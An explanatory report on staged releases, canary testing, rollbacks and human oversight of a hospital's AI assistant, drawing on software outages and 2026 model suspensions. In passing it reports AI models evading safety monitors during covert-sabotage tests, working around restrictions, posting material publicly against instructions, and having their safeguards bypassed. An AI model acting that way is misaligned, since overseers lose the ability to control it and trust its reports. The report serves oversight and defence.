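Few operators would wait 9.4 days without looking at the results, and they shouldn't have to if the new version is doing obvious damage. But a 5% test has a 5% false alarm rate only if operators look once, at the end. The gap between the two groups fluctuates by chance, and each extra look is another opportunity to mistake a fluctuation for a real difference. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% with ten evenly spaced looks and above 40% with hourly looks for 9.4 days. A hospital that checked hourly and stopped at the first significant result would therefore reject many sound fixes.

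Sequential tests solve this by demanding stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm stays below 5% over the whole trial. A simple one starts from the fact that, if the versions are equally safe and the groups are the same size, each harmful reply is as likely to come from one group as from the other. It is like tossing a fair coin. After $N$ harmful replies, of which $x$ came from the canary, the software calculates

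$$M = \frac{2^N}{(N+1)\binom{N}{x}}.$$

$M$ measures how much better a biased coin explains the results than a fair coin does, if every degree of bias was equally plausible beforehand. If the coin is fair, the chance that $M$ ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks. The software can therefore update $M$ after every harmful reply and stop the canary once $M$ reaches 20, provided the canary has the larger share of those replies.

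If the canary had produced 16 harmful replies and the other group three, $M$ would be 27 and the software would stop the release. A fivefold rise in harm would typically produce counts like these in a day and a quarter. A smaller rise takes longer to detect. If harm doubled, $M$ would typically reach 20 after 12 days, with about 60 harmful replies from the canary and 30 from the other group, whereas the fixed test needs 9.4 days. Each extra measure adds false alarms, so if the hospital monitored three measures this way, it should raise the threshold from 20 to 60.

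*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops tests on event counts for software canaries. The tests allow the underlying rate of events to vary over time, which suits a hospital where messages arrive faster in the morning than at night. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a version used at Netflix, which monitors each canary continuously and can stop it automatically. It has caught bugs and slowdowns in new software.

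The Netflix method can compare whole distributions as well as averages, and it lets developers specify which direction of change is bad. The hospital could use this for the evaluator's response times. If most responses got faster and a few got much slower, the average might not change, but more responses would time out.

### Patients and attackers the canary misses

The hospital should assign patients to the two groups at random. A canary of staff volunteers, though convenient, probably wouldn't include messages like those a frightened patient writes at three in the morning. Assigning patients rather than individual messages keeps a conversation from switching versions halfway through. The canary then needs somewhat more replies than the formula gives, because messages from one patient tend to resemble each other. It should also run for whole weeks where possible, since weekend messages may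 differ.

Even a random canary contains few rare cases. It would include about two of the day's 40 dose-change drafts. In the approval tests, the ibuprofen fix wrongly held about four extra replies a day out of 400, and the canary would include about one of those every five days. The hospital would learn far more by replaying a month's 12,000 painkiller replies.

Attackers are harder to sample. If one person is trying to trick the assistant into revealing other patients' records, there is a 95% chance that they aren't in the canary group. A canary release with no incidents is therefore almost no evidence that the new version resists attack. An attacker with several accounts could also find out which ones are still on the old version and attack from those.

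The hospital can partly make up for this by running strategies A, B and C directly against the new version during the shadow stage. This covers the attacks those strategies can produce, but people may invent new attacks once the fix blocks the old route.

### What a delayed fix costs

Releasing a fix in stages prolongs the harm the old version is already doing, which the calculations so far have left out. Suppose a gap causes 20 harmful replies a day and the hospital holds the fix at 5% of traffic for 9.4 days. The other 95% of patients still use the old version, so they receive $20 \times 0.95 \times 9.4$, or about 179, harmful replies that the fix would have prevented.

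A larger canary greatly reduces this harm. With half the traffic in each group, the hospital would collect 23,500 replies per group in 0.94 days, and the gap would cause only about nine more harmful replies in the unprotected half. If the fix unexpectedly doubled the overall rate of harm, either plan would expose about the same number of patients to the fix before the test ended and cause about 24 extra harmful replies.

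The small canary is better for faults that show up quickly, since it limits how many patients they reach. It is also safer when reviewers are slow to confirm harm. If they took a day, a bad fix would cause 25 extra harmful replies in that time at 50% of traffic but only 2.5 at 5%. The hospital could run an urgent fix at 5% for a few hours to catch gross faults, then raise it to 50% to measure rare harm. A routine fix that prevents little harm can stay at 5% for the full canary.

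### Cloudflare's two outages

Security companies have strong reasons to skip the stages, because attackers adapt quickly. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, uses a machine-learning model to tell bots from people. In 2025, its software rebuilt a data file used by the model every five minutes and sent it to the whole network without stages.

On 18 November 2025, the file broke much of the network. Cloudflare (2025) explains in its post-mortem that a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC had made the query that generated the file return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 traits of web traffic, and the software that read it allowed at most 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit and the software crashed, so visitors to customers' sites saw error pages.

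Customers on an older version of the software got no error pages, but the older version gave all their traffic a bot score of zero. Those who blocked suspected bots therefore turned away many real visitors. A monitor that counted only crashes would have missed this. Similarly, a hospital that counted only software errors would miss a fix that blocks good replies.

Errors began at 11:28 and an automated test detected them three minutes later, but core traffic wasn't largely back to normal until 14:30. Part of the delay came from the network failing, recovering and failing again, which misled staff into suspecting an attack at first. This happened because Cloudflare was releasing the database change gradually, so each rebuild of the file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query. Staging the database change had made the fault harder to diagnose, because the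 next component passed the database's output to everyone.

On 5 December, a second outage affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. Staff were releasing an urgent protection against a newly disclosed vulnerability, and Cloudflare (2025) says they released it gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they switched the tool off through a system that reached every server within seconds. They believed switching it off would not affect customers, but it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The bug affected only customers who used both an older version of the software and a particular set of rules, so a canary without such customers would have shown no problem.

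Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the plan that followed, identifies the common cause. The company already released software in stages, first to its employees, then to customers on free plans and then more widely. It had not released configuration, the data and settings that control how the software behaves, in the same way. The hospital could easily make the same distinction, because an update batch is mostly thresholds, blocked phrases and lists of audited classes.

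Cloudflare's follow-up report, *Code Orange* (2026), describes a new system called Snapstone, which packages configuration changes, releases them gradually, monitors the results and reverses a bad change automatically. Software that can't read a new file keeps using the last good one. If there isn't one, the software follows its product's rule, which is either to let traffic through with fewer checks or to stop it. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and updates the least critical groups first.

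Cloudflare predicts that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it, which is plausible for a fault that causes errors immediately. The stages can also be short. In one week, a single service started more than 50 releases, often with several in progress at once. Crashes can show up within minutes, but a doubling of rare harm at the hospital takes days to detect, so copying Cloudflare's timing would protect patients only from faults that show up quickly.

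### A rule for emergencies

The hospital needs a faster route for severe failures, and it should write the rules for that route before an emergency. One possible rule allows an emergency release under these conditions:

- Verification has confirmed a breach of a norm of severity 4 or 5, and the normal stages would leave at least ten more harmful replies.
- The change can only hold or block replies. It can't send any that the old version would have stopped.
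- Two operators who didn't write the fix approve it, along with every accompanying change.
- The fix runs at 5% of traffic for one hour before it reaches everyone.
- A person who took no part in the decision reviews it within one working day.

The clause on accompanying changes comes from Cloudflare's December outage, in which the company staged the urgent change but not the minor one that accompanied it. The hour at 5% produces about 104 replies, and if none of them fails, the hospital can rule out a failure rate above about 3%. Delaying the full release by that hour allows, on average, less than one more harmful reply from the gap that causes 20 a day.

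A change that only blocks replies can still do harm, for example by blocking the preset message that tells patients with chest pain to call emergency services. The change must therefore exempt such messages.

The later review covers the full replay, the drafts the fix has blocked and whether the emergency was real. If nobody does the review on time, the fix should stay in place, because letting it expire automatically would reopen the gap. The software could refuse all other releases until someone completes the review.

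### Staged access to GPT-6 Astra

AI developers also release models in stages, though usually by choosing who gets access. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

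OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra-class models had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI then opened access on two tracks, which allowed it to widen access to the model without giving everyone its most dangerous abilities. The general model went first to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and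 then extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Early testers whom OpenAI selects for defensive work have little reason to attack anyone, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about what will happen when criminals get access. Selecting testers does limit who could do damage while the company is still learning. *Path to Astra* doesn't specify what result would allow the next stage to begin or how long each stage should last.

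OpenAI also runs monitors that automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before the task continues, while a task that reaches the model through another company's software stops. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break restrictions. However, Astra could sometimes evade the monitors in tests where OpenAI instructed it to sabotage a task without being noticed, and activity that the monitors miss is not automatically stopped.

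OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered release frustrated users and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. The delay is more serious for defenders outside the first groups, who have to wait for a tool that could find flaws in their systems before an attacker does.

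## Rolling a change back

Suppose version 45 of the hospital's evaluator and rules, a batch of five fixes, has reached every patient. At full load, a fault that the canary didn't reveal makes one more reply in 100 harmful. Returning to version 44 would stop this, but the hospital also has other ways to undo or contain a bad change:

| Way to undo | What happens | Main cost | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
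| Revert a batch | The evaluator, rules and thresholds return to an earlier version | The batch's good fixes go too | Any operator for the previous version, two for an older one |
| Restore a model | An earlier model writes the replies | Checks tuned to the newer model may suit the old one badly | Two operators |
| Tighten a threshold | The system holds more drafts | More review work | Any operator, within the set bounds |
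| Switch off a tool | The assistant can no longer change bookings, for example | Staff do that work | Any operator |
| Suspend the service | Patients get a fixed acknowledgement | Staff have to answer about 2,083 messages an hour | Any operator for an hour, two for longer |

Reverting a batch is the usual remedy, because fixes in Malomgré and Simoens's design don't change the model. Restoring an earlier version of the model makes sense if the model itself has got worse, as when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in 2025.

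Tightening a threshold can be quick, but staff can check at most 120 drafts a day. Under the register of settings, threshold changes must also wait for the next approved release. The hospital should let a tighter value within the approved bounds take effect at once, as it already does for an operator's change that stops appointment replies from failing open.

An operator could combine these measures by suspending one class of replies within a minute, then reverting the batch. The switch that suspends replies has to exist beforehand, though. As the software blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Rollback Is the Product*, adding a switch during an outage requires the kind of release that staff are trying to avoid.

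### From trigger to record

The hospital should decide before a release what will trigger a roll-back. One trigger could be 20 confirmed harmful replies within six hours. Reviewers normally find about ten in that time, so chance alone would set off this trigger about once every two months. With version 45's fault, the software would flag about 20 cases an hour, but confirming those 20 would take two hours of staff time.

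Software can also roll back a release on its own. According to paddo, the payments company Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases for failing their checks. Stripe didn't say how many of the reversals were false alarms.

Someone then has to order the rollback. In the Flywheel design, the blue team decides whether to reverse a release and the release manager carries it out, but the paper doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. Letting any one operator restore the previous version avoids the delay such a disagreement could cause.

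The operator then chooses which version to restore, usually the previous one, unless it has a worse flaw or can't read data the new version has written.

The order must reach every server. Malomgré and Simoens call for a "bounded propagation delay", a limit on how long this takes, but give no figure. If the assistant runs on 40 servers, each could check for the current order every five minutes and stop sending replies after 15 minutes without receiving a valid response. Without such a rule, a server that missed the order would keep running version 45. It would send about 52 replies an hour, with one extra harmful reply every two hours, too few to stand out in the daily totals.

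Operators can confirm that the rollback has spread by searching the loop's record for decisions that version 45 made after the rollback order. They also need to confirm that the harm has stopped. The number of harmful replies the software flags should fall from about 19 an hour to about two. Version 44 needs to recheck any drafts that version 45 approved but the system hasn't sent.

Finally, the release manager records a signed roll-back event. The entry should state who gave the order, why, and when each step happened. It should also bar version 45 from release. The roll-back reopens the failures that version 45's five fixes addressed, so an automated loop could write and release the same faulty fix again.

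### Who may narrow a deployment

AI companies' public documents are less clear about this authority. In the documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied, a senior safety officer may authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. The documents also describe a power to pause, restrict or reroute a model's use if confidence in it drops, but don't say who holds this power.

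Carlucci and colleagues summarise this as having a named controller who may expand deployment but none who may reduce it. Their own table, however, lists the same officer as able to "authorise or restrict" deployment scope when making scaling decisions, so the gap is narrower than their summary suggests. The officer can plan a limited deployment, but the documents don't name anyone who can shrink a running one after something goes wrong. They also don't specify what information the officer would receive.

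The companies may well have assigned this job internally, but the study couldn't check this. A hospital buying a model from such a company could still reasonably ask for the name and phone number of the person who can withdraw it at night.

### Versions that work together

Version 44 worked with the surrounding software when the hospital released it. If staff have since changed the model or the format of patients' records, going back to it creates an untested combination.

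Suppose version 45 replaced the chart's "kidney disease" field with one for the stage of the disease. After a rollback, version 44 would find the old field empty and treat the patient as having no kidney disease. The hospital can prevent this by keeping the old field alongside the new one and filling in both until it no longer needs version 44.

Mixed versions can also cause problems while a change is spreading. According to paddo, Microsoft's Azure Front Door service failed for eight and a half hours in October 2025 after two versions of its control system processed valid customer settings and triggered a dormant bug. Microsoft released changes in stages and kept a copy of the last good settings, but it had no test that covered both versions at once.

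Restoring a model raises a similar problem. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a model upgrade can leave monitors miscalibrated overnight, because they were calibrated to the old model. Going back to the old model could cause the same mismatch if the hospital had since recalibrated its monitors to the new one.

A roll-back should restore a combination of model, evaluator and software that has already run together. Malomgré and Simoens report results only for batches applied in the forward direction, so their results do not show how well their software handles a roll-back.

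### Stopping a forced downgrade

An attacker may want the hospital to go back to an old version. Suppose a carefully worded message could make version 38 reveal other patients' records, and version 39 fixed this. Version 38 still has a valid signature, and so does the old order to run it. An attacker who had recorded that order could resend it to the servers, and a server that checked only the signature would run version 38 again.

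Malomgré and Simoens call for signed update metadata and "anti-rollback checks", but don't explain how the checks work. A common approach in software updates is to give each signed order a serial number, separate from the version that it names. A server then obeys an order only if:

- the signature is valid and recent;
- the serial number is no lower than any that the server has already accepted;
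- the version is on a signed list of allowed versions.

If the servers have accepted an order with serial number 57, they reject a replay of the old order to run version 38, which had serial number 50. To return to version 44, an operator signs a new order with serial number 58. The servers can distinguish this authorised roll-back from a replay because its serial number is higher than the last one they accepted, even though the version number is lower.

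If different people sign the list of allowed versions, a thief with an operator's key could order a return to version 44 but not to version 38. Requiring a recent signature stops an attacker from keeping the servers on an old version by blocking new orders. The attacker could still interrupt the service, because servers stop sending replies after 15 minutes without a fresh order. A server restored from a backup must fetch the latest serial number before it starts, or it could accept an old order.

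Similar checks help against accidents. In October 2025, according to paddo, one copy of an automated program at Amazon's cloud business stalled, then resumed and applied an old plan after another copy had applied a newer one. The resulting failure took down a major database service for nearly three hours.

Once a version is removed from the list, the hospital can no longer roll back to it. Nearly every version has some flaw that a later one fixed, so the hospital should ban only versions whose flaws could cause severe harm or help an attacker. Before each release, it should check that at least one earlier version is still allowed and works.

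### How much harm happens before the roll-back

The expected number of extra harmful replies is

$$E = r \times f \times h \times (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{spread}}),$$

where $r$ is the number of replies an hour, $f$ is the share of traffic on the new version and $h$ is the added rate of harm. The three times cover noticing the fault, deciding to roll back and getting every server onto the old version.

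The hospital sends 2,083 replies an hour. Suppose version 45 makes an extra 1% of replies harmful, and the three steps take five hours, two hours and one hour. A full release would then produce about 167 extra harmful replies ($2{,}083 \times 0.01 \times 8$). A canary release with 5% of traffic would produce about eight in the same time.

| Improvement | Total hours | Extra harmful replies at full release |
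|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 167 |
| Detection takes 2.5 hours instead of 5 | 5.5 | 115 |
| The decision takes 15 minutes instead of 2 hours | 6.25 | 130 |
| The spread takes 10 minutes instead of 1 hour | 7.2 | 149 |

Faster detection reduces harm the most here, but a faster decision is probably the easiest improvement, since it mainly requires someone on duty who already has the authority to roll back. The formula slightly overstates the harm during the spread. If servers switch evenly over the hour, about ten fewer patients receive a harmful reply than calculated.

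The canary's twentyfold advantage also depends on staff detecting the fault equally fast at both sizes, which is plausible if a single bad reply reveals it. If they can recognise the fault only after a certain number of harmful replies, a canary takes longer to reach that number. In the example, staff detect the fault at full release after about 104 harmful replies. If the canary needed the same number, its total would be about 107 instead of eight. It would still prevent most of the harm that occurs during the decision and the spread.

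### CrowdStrike's withdrawn file

The exposure sum stops growing when the old version is running again, but the damage may continue. In July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty content file to Windows computers that used its protection software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) dates the release to 04:09 UTC on 19 July and the reversal to 05:27, 78 minutes later. The file had already done widespread damage by then, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops.

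CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crashes to a mismatch between versions. The definition for this type of file listed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to look it up. One of the new rules required a specific value, so the software tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic validator had approved the file because its checks were also based on 21 inputs.

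Withdrawing the file protected computers that connected later, but it couldn't repair those that kept crashing before they could download the correction, so staff had to fix many machines individually. Many were back within hours, but CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number online was just over 97% of its pre-update level on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July. That number typically varies by about 1% from week to week, so the last figure is close to normal.

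CrowdStrike's customers could stay one or two versions behind on its main software, but not on content files. CrowdStrike has since given them control over these files too. It now deploys the files in widening stages after a canary release, and rolls them back if problems appear. It also planned to test the roll-back process.

The main lesson for the hospital is to keep the program that receives roll-back orders separate from the software it replaces. If version 45 crashed a server, that program could still start version 44 from a local copy.

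### What a roll-back leaves behind

Returning to version 44 doesn't recall the 167 harmful replies. The hospital has to find the patients who received them among the roughly 16,700 who got replies in those eight hours, assuming one reply each. Checking every reply by hand would take 100,000 minutes, or about 139 days of review time. The two automated checks described earlier would narrow the search to about 165 replies, including some that were harmful for other reasons. Staff could review those in 990 minutes, but the automated checks would miss about 32 of the 167. The hospital might do better with a check written for this fault, or by contacting everyone whose message concerned the affected subject.

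Actions that reach outside the system need their own corrections. If the assistant cancelled an appointment, another patient may have taken the slot. paddo makes the same point about sent emails and moved money, and recommends writing the correcting procedure before anyone needs it. For the hospital, that could mean a prepared apology, a list of people to call and a way to reserve emergency appointments.

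Published information can spread before anyone withdraws it. During an internal test, an OpenAI model posted a new training method to a public competition page, despite instructions to report only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other competitors had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it. The method was harmless enough, but a patient's private details could spread the same way.

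A restored version can repeat a fault if it reads data that changed under the faulty version. If version 45 allowed a wrong summary into a patient's chart, version 44 would still use that summary as evidence after the roll-back. The hospital needs to mark everything the assistant wrote while the faulty version was running, so that staff can correct it or exclude it from the data used for later drafts.

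A roll-back also removes the batch's good fixes. Suppose four of version 45's five fixes together prevented 20 harmful replies a day, while the fifth caused 12. Going back would then add eight harmful replies a day. With 500 extra harmful replies a day, as in the main example, the hospital should clearly go back, but with a milder fault, removing only the bad fix might be better. That would create a new version, which would need its own tests because the other four fixes may depend on the removed one.

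Patients may also have started to rely on the new version. If version 45 let them renew prescriptions by message, some would keep trying after the roll-back and might run out of medicine while they waited. The old version should recognise such requests and pass them to staff.

### Two models taken out of use in 2026

Two developers suspended models in 2026. By their own accounts, both removed access and then restored it with stronger safeguards, rather than simply going back to an earlier version.

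OpenAI's long-running model sometimes worked around restrictions during limited internal use. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused access to the model and had begun to restore it "several weeks" earlier. It didn't say who made the decision to pause access or how long the pause lasted.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing, and added the whole-session monitor and incident-based tests described earlier. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention since. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a few weeks of limited use by the company's own staff.

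Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. After learning of this, the US government ordered Anthropic to block access by all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off the model and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

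Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that a narrow weakness shouldn't lead to the recall of a widely used model and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, which makes the order hard to judge from outside.

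The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the suspension. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. A US government testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards. The restored service differed slightly from the original because the new filter interrupts more harmless programming work.

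Anthropic doesn't say what condition the government set for lifting the order. It acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious such a weakness is, and proposes scoring four things: how much an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the weakness allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. An agreed score could help a company or a government decide whether to add a filter, restrict some users or withdraw a model.

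A hospital that orders a roll-back could set its own conditions for bringing the version back. For version 45, it could require a test that reproduces the fault at full load, a repaired batch that passes that test, and a new staged release. Two operators would then have to approve the return, even if only one had ordered the withdrawal.

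## Checking that operators can steer, and dividing their time

The hospital's operators can withdraw version 45 with a single order, but only if someone notices the fault, understands it and acts. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, say it is a mistake to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) summarises a 2025 research seminar that identified four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need access to the relevant facts, the power to change what happens, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. A roll-back button gives them only part of that power. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls oversight "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is officially present but can't exercise independent judgement in practice.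 An example would be a nurse who has six minutes to check a draft and can't open the patient's chart.

### What automation does to its supervisors

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* argues that automation leaves people with the cases it can't handle, but takes away the routine work that maintained their skills and kept them aware of what the system was doing. They are therefore least prepared when their help is most needed. The paper is an analysis and doesn't report an experiment.

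Endsley and Kiris tested part of this idea in 1995. They gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system (software that recommends decisions), varied how much control people kept, and then made the system fail. Lower awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had. This is a reason for the hospital's operators to keep reading some raw drafts every day, even if the software's summaries are good.

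A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. Accountability may reduce it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less bias.

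They also cite Shen and Tamkin's 2026 randomised experiments on developers learning a new programming library. AI help impaired the developers' understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly more efficient on average. A person needs those skills to review an AI system's code.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

The largest recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In manual mode, the agent asks the user's permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company's undated engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%, but the two figures may cover different users or periods. In auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced in March,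 software rather than the user judges the agent's actions.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

| Who stopped the dangerous command | Commands | Share |
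|---|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 | 13.0% |
| Auto mode only | 800 | 76.0% |
| The tester only | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

The testers stopped 143 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode stopped 89%. Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode would have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That pattern fits fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people.

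Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at stake, which may have made them less careful than usual. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this could have made them more careful.

Claude Code users are more willing to object to plans, and reject 39% of them. Some of those rejections may be about taste or cost, so the figure doesn't show that people would spot a dangerous plan. It does suggest that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones, which supports having the hospital's operators judge rules and releases.

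Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or turned off requests about shell commands.

Auto mode has its own version of Bainbridge's irony. It returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. These are probably the hardest sessions, and the user has had little recent practice at judging commands. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and its own test is a reason to check that such reviews work.

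### The case that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make people worse at supervising them. A user has to pursue a goal while approving the agent's steps and anticipating its mistakes. Users can't read everything the agent produces, so they take shortcuts, such as assuming it will do exactly what its plan describes. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the knowledge they need to judge it.

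Training can then reinforce the problem if developers treat quick approvals as evidence of good work, because they may train agents to produce confident, easily skimmed output, which people approve even faster. The hospital's loop could create a similar cycle without any retraining, because a breach that a tired reviewer wrongly clears also gets less testing later.

One of three objections Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a multi-step plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt.

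Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The reply is that better tools are necessary but not sufficient, because users rarely study explanations in detail and a wrong explanation can mislead them. A better interface also can't fully relieve fatigue after a long session, so employers have to provide breaks and rotate staff.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. The reply is that nobody has yet shown this, and that much alignment training relies on human ratings. Tired or overly trusting raters would pass their weaknesses on to the system.

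The replies about tools and alignment are persuasive, but the reply about adaptation has less evidence. It relies partly on users' own reports and on an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Writing with AI isn't the same as reviewing its work, and neither source follows professional reviewers over months. It matters whether reviewers are tired or have lost skill, because a break can cure fatigue, but to regain a lost skill the hospital's reviewers would need to answer some patient messages without AI.

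### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to check whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. Independent auditors choose a completed piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. They study it without telling the people who made it, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors can use AI tools to find and display material, but they must answer questions themselves.

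Each important part needs at least one person who can explain it. The group needs to understand the design, the code and its own decisions thoroughly, and to know the results well. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can.

| Grade | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Adequate answers on every part examined | None, though auditors may suggest improvements |
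| Conditional pass | A gap in a less critical part, or one left by a departing colleague | A deadline for closing the gap |
| Failure | A serious gap in an important part, or a pattern of gaps | Any release that depends on the work stops until auditors verify a remedy |

Missing the meeting also puts the work on hold. After repeated failures, a team can lose its authority to release anything and be forced to roll back earlier releases. Contributors can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The audited company's leaders enforce the restrictions while the auditors monitor compliance, so the power to stop work depends on the company's commitment to it.

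The paper gives a fictional example of what the audits might catch. A team's software tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team lead says the ranking leaves out any test run that ends early. In fact, the code replaces missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first. The team fails the audit, even though colleagues had reviewed every code change and every automated check had passed.

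If a share $f$ of a company's work would fail, $n$ randomly chosen audits find at least one failure with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. Seventeen audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure when a quarter of the work would fail. If only 5% would fail, a 90% chance requires 45 audits.

Bodkin and colleagues support their concern with data from 2,135 public code repositories run by 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median amount of code that a regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for code with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other code.

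This shows that reviewers comment less on each line, but they may not be reviewing less overall. Nearly three times as much code, with comments at 46% of the old rate, would mean about 30% more comments per contributor, though this calculation combines figures from different groups. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use, roughly the same as before. Comments fell for both kinds of code, so AI use may not be the only cause. However, some AI use leaves no trace.

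No AI company has tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 auditor hours and 150 staff hours. The pilot would test whether auditors agree with each other, but it wouldn't test the power to stop work, because its findings wouldn't bind the company. If auditors found no gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether staff understood everything or the audits were too weak to find the gaps.

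The hospital could try a smaller version by asking two people involved in a recent approval to spend 30 minutes a month explaining what the batch changed and which cases nobody tested. If 10% of approvals would fail this check, the hospital would have a 72% chance of finding at least one in 12 meetings.

### Testing the operators

Besides auditing what operators know, the hospital has to test what they do under normal working conditions. The programme below takes about 20 minutes of staff time a day in total.

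| Test | Method | What to measure | Staff minutes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Place 60 known failures among flagged cases | Share that reviewers catch | 360 |
| Roll-back drill | Simulate one fault without warning | Time until the order, and until the last server obeys it | 60 |
| Missing display | Review 30 logged cases with one display and 30 without it, once a quarter | Difference in correct decisions | 120 |
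| Comprehension audit | Question two people about one approval | Gaps in their knowledge | 60 |
| Override rate | Use verdicts that staff already record | How often staff reject the software's recommendation | 0 |
| Review time | Use existing timestamps | Minutes per case, by difficulty | 0 |

Staff can make seeded errors by changing the details of past breaches. Software has to stop a seeded draft from reaching a patient even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic's test had a similar safeguard, so approving a dangerous command did not run anything.

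Suppose reviewers catch 48 of 60 seeded errors, or 80%. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, known as the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p = 0.8$, $n = 60$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 88%. If the seeds resemble real failures, reviewers miss about eight of the 40 or so harmful replies among the day's 90 flagged cases, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from five to 13. The automated checks send 81% of harmful replies to reviewers, who catch 80% of those, so the whole process catches about 65%.

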